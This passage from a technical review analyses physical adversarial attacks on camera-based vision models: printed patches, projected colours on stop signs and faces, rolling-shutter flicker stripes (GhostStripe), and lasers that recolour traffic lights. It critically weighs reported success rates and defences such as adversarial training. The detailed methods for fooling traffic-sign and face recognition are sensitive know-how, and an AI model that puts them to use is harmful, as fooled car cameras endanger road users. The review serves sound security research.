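No one seems to have independently repeated the six-camera experiment yet. The preprint *Challenging AI+Camera Systems with Physical Adversarial Attacks* describes the same game and also uses two cameras and four smartphones, so it is probably another account of the same work. Zhao and colleagues cite CAP as an example of an attack that simulates an ISP, but did not test it.

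*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication. It compares its own patch with CAP and four other earlier patches on eight detectors, in digital tests on the same collection of pedestrian pictures that Wei and colleagues used. The scores are mean average precision in per cent, with the detector's output on clean pictures counting as 100%, so lower scores mean a more effective attack.

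| Detector | AdvPatch | T-SEA | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| YOLOv3 | 13.9 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8.7 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| YOLOv4 | 19.7 | 23.1 | 21.2 |
| YOLOv5 | 13.4 | 8.8 | 10.8 |
| YOLOv8 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 14.7 |
| YOLOv9 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 13.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.4 | 31.2 | 35.7 |

CAP beat AdvPatch on seven of the eight detectors, but mostly by two or three points. On YOLOv5 it led by 2.6 points, whereas Wei and colleagues had measured a lead of 30. The two groups set up their tests differently, so the absolute scores are not comparable. Still, the small gap fits the suspicion that AdvPatch did badly in the original comparison because it was not fitted to the detector.

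T-SEA scored lower than CAP on six of the eight detectors. Yan and colleagues report no success rates for this comparison, so extra boxes could again explain the difference. Because they did not vary the camera or its processing, their results neither confirm nor contradict the claim that CAP works across cameras.

### Defences against the printed patch

Wei and colleagues tested three defences, but not the RAW-based one that had helped to inspire their attack. The JPEG defence compresses each picture before it reaches the detector. SAC ("segment and complete") looks for patches and removes them. Adversarial training adds attacked pictures, labelled with the correct answers, to the detector's training data. Wei and colleagues did this separately for each of the three versions of CAP.

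The table gives physical success rates in per cent for the three versions of the patch. The last three columns show results for the retrained detectors, each named after the patch version used in its training.

| Patch | No defence | JPEG compression | SAC | Training: no ISP model | Training: random settings | Training: worst-case settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ISP model | 70.0 | 90.8 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
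| Random settings | 68.3 | 89.2 | 68.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Worst-case settings | 95.8 | 93.3 | 95.8 | 1.7 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

(The 4.0% is probably a misprint for 4.2%, or five pictures, because no whole number out of 120 gives 4.0%.)

With JPEG compression, the two weaker patches each succeeded in 25 more of 120 pictures. Wei and colleagues conclude only that compression is ineffective and don't discuss the increase. The detector's confidence in many of these pictures may have been just above the threshold of 0.25, so that a slight loss of detail pushed it below. This would also fit the digital results, in which compression changed the average precision by less than one point, since the threshold there was so low that a small drop in confidence would have had little effect.

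With compression, the advantage of the game almost disappears. The patch without an ISP model succeeded in 109 of the 120 pictures and the full CAP in 112. Modelling the camera might therefore help an attacker very little against a system that compresses its pictures heavily before analysing them. The experiment used one kind of compression on one set of photographs, so this needs testing on real video systems.

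SAC changed none of the physical success rates, but on the edited files it raised the average precision under the full CAP from 37.7% to 46.0%.

Adversarial training worked far better. It cut the patch's success rate in physical tests to between 0 and 11%, and lowered average precision on pictures without patches from 85.0% to between 84.0% and 84.6%. Training on one version of the patch also protected against the other two, though each detector did best against the version it had been trained on.

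But after this training, the detectors did better on people with patches than on people without them, with average precision between 91.6% and 96.3% on pictures with patches and about 84% on clean ones. A patch covers part of the person, so it should make detection harder. The detectors may have learned to treat the patch as a sign of a person.

*Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how ordinary adversarial training can teach a detector to treat the attack texture as a sign of a person, because the texture always appears on one. When the researchers showed such a detector the texture without a person, it reported a person in 46.9% of cases. An attacker could exploit this by sticking patches to walls to make the detector report people who aren't there. Their training method adds examples of the texture alone, labelled as containing nobody, and teaches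 the detector to produce similar internal features for a person with and without the texture. This reduced the false reports to 7.3%. Wei and colleagues did not photograph their patch without a person, so it is unknown how often their retrained detectors would have made the same mistake.

The success rates after adversarial training also apply only to an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence. The physical study consists of 720 photographs of six patches, all made for the original detector. An attacker who knew about the retraining could compute a new patch against the retrained model, and defences usually perform much worse against attacks adapted to them.

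*PBCAT*, by Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), tested defences in this stricter way, recomputing each attack against the defended detector. The tests used Faster R-CNN, digital pictures and AdvPatch, so the numbers are not directly comparable with those for CAP. The undefended detector had an average precision of 37.3% under attack, and SAC raised it to 57.1%. Training on square patches alone gave 35.4%, no better than the undefended detector.

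Li and colleagues then combined patches with very faint perturbations over the whole picture, and concentrated the patches on areas where they would do the most damage. This raised the average precision under attack to 77.6%, and lowered it on clean pictures by less than one point. They also placed the patches at random positions on each person, because a detector can otherwise use a patch's fixed position to predict the person's box.

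They tested mainly on digital pictures, arguing that physical attacks are usually weaker, so a defence that works on digital pictures should also work in the real world. CAP's higher success rate on photographs is a reason for caution about that argument, even if different thresholds explain it. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, re-examined 11 defences because earlier evaluations had been inconsistent and incomplete. CAP still needs to be tested with a new patch that is optimised against an adversarially trained detector, printed, and photographed with several cameras.

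## Colours projected onto objects

A projector can recolour an object that the attacker never touches, and the attacker can switch the colours on for a moment and off again. Biton and colleagues used one to optimise their patches in the real scene. But projected light follows different rules from ink. Ink changes a surface's reflectance $r$, while a projector adds to the light that falls on the surface. With $a(\lambda)$ for the ambient light and $p(\lambda)$ for the projected light, the sensor equation becomes

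$$\phi_i = \int \big(a(\lambda) + p(\lambda)\big)\, r(\lambda)\, c_i(\lambda)\, d\lambda$$

A projector can only add light, so it can't put a black square on a white sign. An attacker can partly get around this by projecting grey light onto the whole object and then dimming it in some areas. Automatic exposure also helps the attacker, because a camera that shortens its exposure for the bright areas darkens the rest of the image.

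The surface reflects the ambient light together with the projection, and absorbs most of the light in colours it reflects poorly. In an invented example, a red surface reflects 50% of red light and 5% of green and blue light. The ambient light is white, with equal amounts of red, green and blue, and the projector adds 800 units of pure green. The camera sets its exposure so that the red pixel value is always 200, and applies a gamma of 2.2.

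| Ambient light | Reflected red | Reflected green | Reflected blue | Pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 60 | 46 | 6 | 200, 177, 70 |
| 300 | 150 | 55 | 15 | 200, 127, 70 |
| 600 | 300 | 70 | 30 | 200, 103, 70 |
| 18,000 | 9,000 | 940 | 900 | 200, 72, 70 |

Without the projector, the pixel values are 200, 70 and 70 at every light level. The same projection therefore turns the surface yellow in dim light and orange in brighter light. It has almost no effect in the last row, which is about as bright as a sunny day if the units are lux. A printed sticker doesn't fade like this, because brighter ambient light multiplies all its colours equally.

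In any one channel, the contrast between a lit area and an unlit one next to it is $(a+p)/a = 1 + p/a$, where $a$ is the ambient light and $p$ is the projected light. This ratio is 7.7 at 120 units of ambient light, 2.3 at 600 and 1.04 at 18,000. The surface's reflectance cancels out, but a dark surface returns so little light that noise can hide the difference.

### A colour model fitted to a stop sign

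A printer has one gamut for a given paper, but the colours a projector can produce vary across a surface and change with the room light and the camera's exposure. *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces the non-printability score with a model that predicts the recorded colour $c_o$ from the surface's own colour $c_s$ and the projected colour $c_p$.

They first recorded a real stop sign without any projection. Then they lit it with 27 uniform colours in turn, three levels each of red, green and blue, and filmed the results with a webcam. They took the median of ten frames to suppress sensor noise. Between colours they showed the unlit sign again, because the webcam's picture took several frames to settle after each change. For every distinct colour on the sign, they averaged the recorded colours of all the pixels that shared it. A small neural network $\mathcal{P}$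 then learned to minimise

$$\sum_{c_s,\,c_p} \big\lVert \mathcal{P}(c_s, c_p) - c_o \big\rVert_1$$

The average error was below 1% per channel, or about two levels out of 255, though this was measured on the colours used to fit the model. The fitted model also shows that the surface limits the attacker, who could turn the white parts of the sign bluish but could only make the red parts a different shade of red.

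To design the projected image $w$, Lovisotto and colleagues used expectation over transformation:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\,m}\Big[J\big(f(t + m\cdot\mathcal{P}(x, w))\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\big\lVert \mathcal{P}(x,w) - x\big\rVert_p + TV(w)$$

Here $x$ is the unlit sign, $t$ is a random road background, and $m$ is a random placement of the sign in it, with varying size, angle and brightness. $J$ is the victim model $f$'s confidence that the picture contains a stop sign. The other terms penalise visible change and fine detail. The simulated brightness varies by up to 13 levels, but the hue doesn't vary, so the optimisation doesn't account for a camera that renders colours differently.

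### Five light levels and a second camera

Lovisotto and colleagues attacked two detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, and two traffic-sign classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, which receive only a cut-out of the sign. They projected onto the sign indoors and filmed it from 1 to 12 metres away, at angles of up to 30° to either side. The projector could put about 800 lux of white light on the sign. Each video frame is a trial, and the attack succeeds if the model doesn't report a stop sign. The table gives success rates in per cent for projections computed against the model being attacked.

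| Ambient light (lux) | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 180 | 99.9 | 91.0 | 85.7 | 100.0 |
| 300 | 96.5 | 14.0 | 48.0 | 100.0 |
| 440 | 49.5 | 3.3 | 43.7 | 97.4 |
| 600 | 17.8 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 57.5 |

The attack weakens in brighter ambient light, as the additive model predicts, but its success depends just as much on the network it targets. At 440 lux the projection nearly always fooled LISA-CNN but almost never Mask R-CNN. Lovisotto and colleagues noticed that Mask R-CNN sometimes recognised the sign by its octagonal outline alone, which light projected onto the surface can't change.

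Some of the successes in brighter light may have little to do with the attack. At 440 lux, GTSRB-CNN missed the sign in 43.7% of frames with the projection made for it, but also in about 40% of frames with the projections made for the two detectors. At 600 lux, it missed the sign in 32.5% of frames with YOLOv3's projection and only 7.2% with its own. For the indoor tests, Lovisotto and colleagues report how often the models miss a sign with no projection only at 180 lux, so GTSRB-CNN may have performed poorly in the brighter scenes regardless of the projection. The result at 120 lux is much more convincing, because GTSRB-CNN missed the sign in at most 6.8% of frames with projections made for other models.

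Lovisotto and colleagues fitted the colour model with the webcam but filmed all the test videos with a phone. The near-perfect success rates at 120 lux therefore show that, in dim light, a projection can still work when the camera changes. The researchers didn't run the same test with the webcam, so the effect of the change is unknown, and it could account for some of the decline at higher light levels.

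They also filmed the sign from a slowly moving car shortly before sunset, at about 120 lux, using the same phone and the projections they had computed indoors. The attack succeeded in every frame against the two classifiers and in over 77% of frames against the detectors. They estimate that ambient light at sunset is about 400 lux on a clear day and 40 lux on an overcast one. Full daylight is far brighter, so this attack is a threat mainly at dusk, at night and indoors.

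Projections can also transfer to an unknown model. Projections computed for either detector hid the sign from Google's commercial Vision service in every sampled frame filmed within six metres at 120 lux.

### Did adversarial training stop the projections?

Lovisotto and colleagues tested three defences on the two classifiers. SentiNet looks for a small region that dominates the model's decision, which is typical of a patch. A projection covers the whole sign, and it evaded SentiNet in 93–100% of the sampled frames. Another defence randomly resizes and pads the picture before classifying it. This didn't help, and at 600 lux it raised the attack's success rate against GTSRB-CNN from 12.8% to 51.4%, probably because it made the classifier worse at recognising the sign in general. (The undefended rates in this comparison differ somewhat from those in the table above.)

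Adversarial training looked much better. At 120 lux, it cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 20.2% for GTSRB-CNN and to 0.1% for LISA-CNN. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures fell from 98.47% to 98.08% for GTSRB-CNN, which means about a quarter more errors, and from 95.90% to 95.55% for LISA-CNN, which means about a twelfth more.

However, a control in the paper's appendix casts doubt on the explanation. Lovisotto and colleagues also retrained LISA-CNN from scratch without adversarial examples, and the projections fooled that version in 0.0% of frames at every light level. The projections were fitted to the old network, so replacing it may have been enough to defeat them. The same comparison isn't possible for GTSRB-CNN, because two tables in the paper are inconsistent about which results belong to the adversarially trained version.

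After adversarial training, the attack's success rate against GTSRB-CNN was 20.2% at 120 lux and 48.2% at 300 lux, even though the projection is weaker in brighter light. As with the printed patch CAP, the test didn't include an attacker who adapts to the defence, which Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge.

### Inverting the projector and the camera

The stop-sign model learns the colour change from examples. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, used an explicit equation instead, for an attack they call OPAD. If the computer sends the colour $f$ to the projector, the camera records

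$$g = V\,\mathcal{M}(f) + b$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the projector's response, which converts each channel's input value into an amount of light. $V$ is a three-by-three matrix that describes how much each colour of projected light raises each of the camera's channels, and $b$ is the contribution of the ambient light. $V$ and $b$ vary from pixel to pixel because the surface is not uniform. Six photographs of the scene under known projections are enough to estimate the whole model.

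The attacker can now work backwards from the picture that would fool the classifier to the light that would produce it. At each step, an ordinary digital attack proposes a change $\eta$ to the picture $g_0$, which shows the object under plain grey light. OPAD then replaces the proposal with one that the projector can produce:

$$\eta \;\leftarrow\; \mathcal{T}\Big(\big[\mathcal{T}^{-1}(g_0 + \eta)\big]_{[0,1]}\Big) - g_0$$

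$\mathcal{T}$ is the complete path from projector input to recorded colour. The formula inverts this path, clips the projector's input to its possible range, and calculates the colour the camera would record.

Clipping explains why the attack is weaker on some surfaces. Suppose the digital attack requires the camera's green value to rise by 0.10. On a pale cloth where full green light raises it by 0.50, a fifth of the available light is enough. On a red surface where full green light raises it by only 0.05, the projector would need twice its maximum output, so it can produce only half the required change. In such cases $V$ is nearly singular, so some changes in the projected colour barely affect the recorded one. The same happens if a pixel is already saturated, since more light can't raise its value.

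Gnanasambandam and colleagues concluded that fabric and rough surfaces are easy to attack, while shiny or saturated ones, such as a glossy apple or a bright red shirt, are hard.

The OPAD tests used four objects, four target labels, two classifiers and two ways of limiting the change, for a total of 64 trials. A trial succeeded if the classifier gave the target label. Each cell of the table shows the number of successes out of four.

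| Target label | Cardigan | Basketball | Mug | Teddy bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poncho | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wool | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Buckler (a small shield) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Whiskey jug | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total out of 16** | **16** | **8** | **4** | **3** |

OPAD succeeded in 31 of the 64 trials. Most attacks on the mug and the teddy bear failed, which Gnanasambandam and colleagues attribute to the optics rather than the optimisation. That explanation fits a glossy mug but not a teddy bear, since they count textiles among the surfaces that are easy to attack.

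The target label also seems to matter. All three successes with the teddy bear had "wool" as the target, and three of the four with the mug had "whiskey jug". Both targets resemble the original object, so a smaller change was probably enough to fool the classifier. Success may therefore depend on both how large a change the projector can make on a given surface and how large a change the target label requires.

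Modelling every pixel separately seems to help. Gnanasambandam and colleagues compared OPAD with a method by Nguyen and colleagues, originally for faces, that applies one colour correction to the whole scene. With a book as the object and 15 random target labels, OPAD succeeded for 10 labels, including all 3 for which the simpler method succeeded. If the methods were equally good, all seven differences would favour the same method about one time in 64.

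Gnanasambandam and colleagues used the same camera for fitting and testing, but changed its position and settings. A projection that made a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit still worked when they moved the camera by 30°, but failed when they zoomed out too far. Another projection, computed for a sensor gain of ISO 800, worked from ISO 200 to 1600 but failed at 3200, where many pixels were saturated.

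Raising the gain is a much milder test than changing the camera, because it multiplies all three channels by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged until a channel clips. A different camera has different colour filters, which change $V$ itself.

Their analysis also suggests a defence, which they didn't test. Strong, constant lighting could keep the important parts of an object close to saturation, leaving a projector little room to change them. The stop-sign results partly support the idea, since brighter ambient light weakened the attack on all four models. But a nearly saturated picture contains less detail, so the lighting could itself cause the victim model to make errors.

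### Several classifiers at once

OPAD fits its pattern to one classifier and one camera position. In *CAPAA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make a single projection that fools several classifiers and keeps working when the camera moves. They replaced the explicit equation with a neural network that predicts the camera's picture from the projected image. One part of the network learns how the surface distorts the pattern's shape, and another learns how it changes the colours. SPAA, an earlier attack by Huang and Ling that targets one classifier at a time, uses the same simulation.

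For an untargeted attack, the optimiser lowers a weighted sum of the scores $z^{(k)}$ that the classifiers give to the correct label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \omega_k\, z^{(k)}$$

Once the simulated picture fools the classifiers with enough confidence and the change exceeds a chosen size, the optimiser switches to making the pattern less visible. It also concentrates the changes on the parts of the object that most influence the classifiers. A pattern on the background can disappear behind the object or leave the frame when the camera moves.

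Li and colleagues tested ten objects with three classifiers and seven camera poses (the original, four other angles and two other focal lengths). CAPAA caused a wrong label in 82.0% of trials and SPAA in 64.7%. Concentrating the changes on the object made the patterns less visible, and the average success rate was 82.0% with or without it.

The lead over SPAA means less than it seems to. Li and colleagues write that they attacked each classifier individually with SPAA, which should have given it an advantage. But ten objects, seven poses and three classifiers make 210 trials, and SPAA's reported rates, such as 68.73%, don't match whole numbers of successes out of 210. They do match whole numbers out of 630, which implies that they scored each of SPAA's three patterns on all three classifiers, so two thirds of its trials were against a classifier that the pattern wasn't made for.

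CAPAA's advantage was also small on four classifiers that neither method had optimised against. CAPAA succeeded in 29–58% of those trials, two to four percentage points more often than SPAA. Joint optimisation thus helps mainly against the classifiers that the attacker includes.

Li and colleagues moved and zoomed the camera, but they don't report a test with a second one.

### One projection for many viewpoints

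CAPAA simulates the scene from a single camera position, so the optimiser can't evaluate how the pattern looks from any other. Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, solved this by reconstructing the scene in three dimensions. They photographed it from 18 viewpoints under several known projections. They then fitted many small, flat, soft-edged patches (2D Gaussians) to the photographs, giving each patch its own position, orientation, colour and roughness. The fit also estimates the projector's brightness, blur and tone response.

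To predict a picture, the model calculates the projected light that each point reflects towards the camera, $L_{out}$, and adds the ambient light, $L_{amb}$:

$$\hat I = \mathrm{clamp}\Big(\big(L_{out} + L_{amb}\big)^{1/\gamma_c},\, 0,\, 1\Big)$$

This is the additive light model again, followed by a gamma curve $\gamma_c$ for the camera and clipping at black and white. The model has no separate white balance or colour matrix, so the fitted colours include those effects and are valid only for one camera with one set of settings.

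At every step, the optimiser renders the scene from all 18 viewpoints and averages the attack's error over those viewpoints and three classifiers. Han and colleagues then projected the finished pattern onto the real scene and photographed it from 20 new viewpoints. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five scenes.

| Method | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 58.3 | 7.2 |
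| CAPAA | 56.9 | 18.8 |
| VIPA, one pattern per classifier | 67.1 | 21.8 |
| VIPA, one pattern for all classifiers | 74.9 | 32.0 |

The rates reported here are consistent with each pattern made for a single classifier being tested only on that classifier, and CAPAA no longer outperforms SPAA in untargeted attacks. This supports the suspicion about the earlier comparison, although the scenes and two of the three classifiers were different.

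The figures for the attacker's chosen label are better evidence of progress than the untargeted ones, because a classifier is very unlikely to give that label by accident. In the untargeted test, the correct label is the one the classifier gives most often across the viewpoints under plain grey light. If it gives a different label from some unusual angle, that counts as a success for the attack even if the projection had no effect. Han and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

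Surprisingly, one pattern for all three classifiers did better than a separate pattern for each. The joint optimiser keeps strengthening the attack until even the least affected classifier makes an error from the viewpoint least favourable to the attack, so the other classifiers are probably pushed well past the point of error.

Han and colleagues tested whether the extra viewpoints caused the improvement by varying the number of viewpoints in three new scenes. The attack produced the chosen label in 10.2% of trials when optimised over one viewpoint, 29.4% with nine and 51.5% with 18. The untargeted success rate rose from 50.7% to 90.9%. The patterns also became slightly stronger with more viewpoints, but the increase in CIEDE2000 difference, from about 1.4 to 1.6, was small compared with the gain in success.

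With the same 18 viewpoints, the chosen-label rate was 51.5% in these scenes and 32.0% in the original five. The choice of scene can therefore matter as much as the choice between VIPA and CAPAA.

The attack failed on some kinds of surface that also cause problems for other projections. Dark areas of a basketball reflected too little light for an accurate reconstruction, and the leaves of a potted plant hid one another. The object must also stay still, because even a slight movement between the reconstruction and the attack misplaces the pattern. In the one scene for which the paper lists the test viewpoints, the camera was placed at many angles but always 63 to 75 centimetres away.

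Han and colleagues used only one camera. Their patterns are also far subtler than the lights on the stop sign, with an average CIEDE2000 colour difference of about 1.6. Phan and colleagues found that most small perturbations computed for one ISP failed on another, so a pattern that works from a new angle may not work with a new camera.

### Projections onto faces

A face is harder to project onto than a sign or a book because it is curved and moves, and because some of the light enters the skin and spreads sideways before coming out, which blurs fine patterns. ProjAttacker, a method for misleading face recognition, simulates both the way skin reflects projected light and the camera's ISP. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) argue in *Face De-Identification*, a survey of ways to hide a person's identity from cameras, that patterns designed without an ISP model lose much of their effect in realistic pictures,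 and that methods such as ProjAttacker, which model the capture chain, avoid this loss.

In the six-camera test of printed patches, randomly varying the simulated ISP brought no measurable improvement. A projected face attack therefore needs to be fitted with one camera and tested with another, a test that the stop-sign projections passed in dim light.

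## Flickering light and coloured stripes in the image

Anyone near the object can see a projected pattern. Light that changes very quickly looks steady to people but can still leave a coloured pattern in a recording, because most cameras don't record the whole picture at once.

Phones and cars usually have CMOS sensors, which typically lack the memory to hold every pixel's measurement until the chip can read it. The sensors therefore use a rolling shutter, exposing and reading the picture one row at a time, normally from top to bottom. A global shutter exposes all rows together, but it requires extra memory or a more expensive type of sensor.

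Each row of the sensor collects light for the same exposure time $t_e$, but starts slightly later than the row above it, by a delay called the row time $t_r$. If a lamp is on while the sensor exposes some rows and off while it exposes others, the picture has bright and dark stripes. People don't notice the flashing because the eye merges flashes faster than about 50 to 90 times a second.

Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, write the recorded picture as

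$$I(x,y) = I_{amb}(x,y) + I_{sig}(x,y)\, g(y), \qquad g(y) = \frac{1}{t_e}\int_{0}^{t_e} f(t_y + s)\, ds$$

$I_{amb}$ is the picture under ambient light alone, and $I_{sig}$ is the picture the attacker's lamp would produce alone at full power. The lamp's brightness at time $t$ is $f(t)$, between 0 and 1. Row $y$ starts collecting light at time $t_y$, and $s$ is the time since then. $g(y)$ is the lamp's average brightness while the sensor exposes that row. A lamp with separate red, green and blue elements has its own $f$ for each channel, which makes the stripes coloured.

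$g$ depends on the row but not on the position within it, so the attacker can only create horizontal bands of coloured light. As with a projector, each band adds to the ambient light, and the object's own colours show through.

### Stripe width and exposure

Suppose the row time is 10 microseconds, about that of the phone Sayles and colleagues used, and a lamp is on for 1 millisecond and off for 1 millisecond. One cycle of the lamp lasts as long as

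$$\frac{2\ \text{ms}}{0.01\ \text{ms}} = 200 \text{ rows}$$

The picture therefore has alternating bright and dark stripes, each about 100 rows high. A picture with 3024 rows contains about 15 pairs of stripes.

The stripes are distinct only if the exposure is short. With an exposure of 0.5 milliseconds, some rows are exposed only while the lamp is on and others only while it is off. With an exposure of 2 milliseconds, every row is exposed for exactly one lamp cycle, so the stripes disappear. The table shows the range of $g$ for several exposures.

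| Exposure | Length in row times | Darkest row | Brightest row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms (1/2000 s) | 50 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.5 ms | 150 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 ms (1/500 s) | 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 ms | 300 | 33% | 67% |
| 11 ms | 1100 | 45% | 55% |

The stripes return faintly at an exposure of 3 milliseconds because that is one and a half cycles of the flicker. Slower flicker still produces stripes at longer exposures, but fewer of them. At 90 flashes a second, near the limit of what people can see as flicker, this picture would contain fewer than three pairs of stripes.

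A single flash of length $t_{on}$ reaches every row whose exposure overlaps it, or about $(t_e + t_{on})/t_r$ rows. In *They See Me Rollin'*, Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) derived a more exact version of this formula, which closely matched the stripes a laser produced in two cameras. The attacker controls the flash but not the exposure, which the camera sets automatically. In their calculations, an attacker who misjudged the exposure still got a stripe within a factor of two of the intended height about 70% of the time, but in the worst case the stripe was more than four times too tall.

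Automatic exposure makes it hard for the attacker to produce stripes that are both sharp and strongly coloured. When the ambient light doubles, the camera roughly halves its exposure, which makes the stripes sharper. But the attacker's lamp then supplies a smaller share of the light, so the stripes are paler. In a dim room the lamp supplies most of the light, but a long exposure may blur the stripes away.

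### A coffee mug classified as perfume

Sayles and colleagues lit objects with colour-changing LEDs and tried to make an ImageNet classifier give a chosen wrong label. They had white-box access to the classifier. Their optimiser searched for the light sequence that minimised

$$\mathbb{E}_{C,\,T,\,\delta}\Big[J\big(\mathcal{M}(C(I)),\, k\big)\Big]$$

where $J$ is small when the classifier $\mathcal{M}$ gives the target label $k$. This is expectation over transformation with three kinds of variation. $T$ changes the viewpoint and lighting. $C$ changes the colours, using the same random factors of 0.7 to 1.3 per channel that Athalye and colleagues used for their 3D-printed turtle.

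The third, $\delta$, is specific to flickering light. The attacker doesn't know when the camera will take the picture, so the sequence may start at any row. Sayles and colleagues made the sequence repeat after the time the camera takes to capture one picture. A different starting row then moves all the bands up or down, and those that leave the picture at one edge re-enter at the other. The optimiser looked for a sequence that works on average over all these positions.

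They also had to choose targets that stripes could imitate. For each object, they ran a short untargeted attack to find labels the classifier already tended towards under striped light, then excluded near-synonyms such as "cup" for a coffee mug. The table shows the easiest and hardest targets they report, with success rates from simulation.

| Object | Easiest target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|
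| Coffee mug | Perfume, 99% | Pill bottle, 23% |
| Street sign | Monitor and park bench, 99% | Bubble, 26% |
| Soccer ball | Pinwheel, 96% | Thimble, 10% |
| Teddy bear | Tennis ball, 92% | Eraser, 47% |
| Rifle | Bow, 76% | Space bar, 17% |

All these targets had passed the first selection, so success with randomly chosen labels would probably be much lower.

The best-known result is a targeted success rate of 84%, measured on 167 photographs of the mug from various angles, with "perfume" as the target. Mug and perfume were the easiest pairing in the simulation. A second attack, with "whistle" as the target, succeeded in 79% of photographs. The classifier recognised the objects in all the comparison pictures without the attack, although its average confidence was only 68%.

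The test with the 84% success rate used an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, much shorter than a phone usually chooses indoors. At 1/750 of a second, the success rate across viewpoints was 72%. In a separate exposure test, the attack succeeded about 94% of the time at 1/750 of a second or less, weakened as the exposure grew, and stopped working beyond 1/250. At 1/250 of a second, each row averages the light over 400 row times, or 13% of the picture's height.

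The optimisation failed to converge on a single light sequence that worked across widely different levels of ambient light. Sayles and colleagues instead computed a separate sequence for each level and proposed switching between them, which an attacker can do with a lamp but not with a printed patch. The attacker must then know the light level and the camera's exposure at the time. The tests used one phone, so they don't show how another camera's filters and colour correction would affect the coloured bands.

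### Holding the stripes still on a traffic sign

A moving car's camera takes many pictures of each sign, and the car's software may ignore a label that changes from frame to frame. If the lamp repeats its sequence 30 times a second and the camera takes 30.3 frames a second, the stripes drift through the whole picture every $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$ seconds. The sign also grows and moves in the picture as the car approaches, so even stripes that stay on the same rows cross different parts of it.

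*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents GhostStripe, an attack that addresses both problems. A lamp lights the sign with a flicker pattern that repeats in step with the camera's frame rate. A roadside sensor tracks the approaching car, and the system uses the car's distance to predict which rows of the image the sign will occupy.

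In the first version, GhostStripe1, the attacker doesn't know when each frame begins. The stripes stay still, but the attacker can't predict their height and so can't choose which wrong label results. GhostStripe2 adds a sensor inside the car that detects the start of each frame. This allows a targeted attack but requires physical access to the car beforehand.

Guo and colleagues drove a real car towards a stop sign at about 10 km/h, in daytime under partly cloudy skies. The table gives average success rates in per cent, with each video frame counted as a trial. For GhostStripe2, the last column counts only the target label. For methods without a target, it counts the most common wrong label in each run.

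| Method | Any wrong label | Target or most common wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Random coloured stripes | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Optimised stripes without timing control | 54.5 | 22.4 |
| GhostStripe1, white-box | 81.5 | about 50 |
| GhostStripe1, black-box | 73.4 | about 50 |
| GhostStripe2 without tracking the car | 48.2 | 35.3 |
| GhostStripe2, white-box | 89.5 or more in every run | 83.2 |
| GhostStripe2, black-box | 89.5 or more in every run | 82.4 |

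The random-stripe control shows that coloured bands alone do not confuse this classifier, so the attack depends on the particular pattern. Adapting to the car's movement more than doubled targeted success compared with attacking without tracking.

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of "up to 94%", which comes from GhostStripe1's best run. The median run of the white-box version produced a wrong label in 96.8% of frames, but the mean was only 81.5%, so a few runs must have gone much worse. This is probably because the unknown height of the stripes stays the same throughout a run, and some heights are bad for the attacker.

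How much the bands blend also depends on the exposure time. In Guo and colleagues' camera, a sign 75 centimetres high covers about 150 rows at 20 metres, and the row time is 30 microseconds. An exposure of 1/1000 of a second therefore spans 33 rows, so several distinct bands can fit on the sign. An exposure of 1/250 of a second spans 133 rows, and the bands blend over almost the whole sign.

Tests on a one-tenth scale model agreed with this. The targeted attack worked at all tested distances with exposures of 1/750 of a second or less. At 1/500 it worked only when the sign was closer than the equivalent of 17.5 metres, and at 1/250 it never worked. Guo and colleagues argue that car cameras normally use exposures shorter than 1/500 of a second to avoid motion blur. That is plausible in daylight, but a camera may need longer exposures at night, when the lamp would otherwise work best.

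On the road, GhostStripe2 produced its target label in 46.7% of frames when the sign first came into view, and in over 80% within 25 metres of the sign. Speeds of 10, 20 and 30 km/h made no clear difference, but Guo and colleagues didn't test normal traffic speeds.

The sign's shape also mattered. In a stationary test, the untargeted black-box attack caused errors in 81.9% of frames for the stop sign and in none for the triangular "yield" sign. Even the white-box version succeeded in only 54.8% of frames with the yield sign. Horizontal stripes can't change a sign's outline, and the outline had also helped one of the detectors recognise the stop sign with light projected onto it.

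Guo and colleagues tested the complete attack on only one camera model. For two cameras of that model, the relation between the detected start of a frame and the position of a stripe was nearly identical, with errors of at most 6 rows out of 1088. A different model may have a different row time, frame rate and colour filters. The attack's optimisation doesn't vary the colours, unlike that of Sayles and colleagues, so it doesn't account for cameras that render the bands differently.

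### Recolouring a traffic light

An attack on traffic light recognition needs only one stripe of one colour. In *Rolling Colors*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) aimed a pulsed laser at the camera so that a red or green band covered the traffic light in the image. They tried to make a recogniser classify red as green, which could send a car into crossing traffic, or green as red, which could make it brake without reason.

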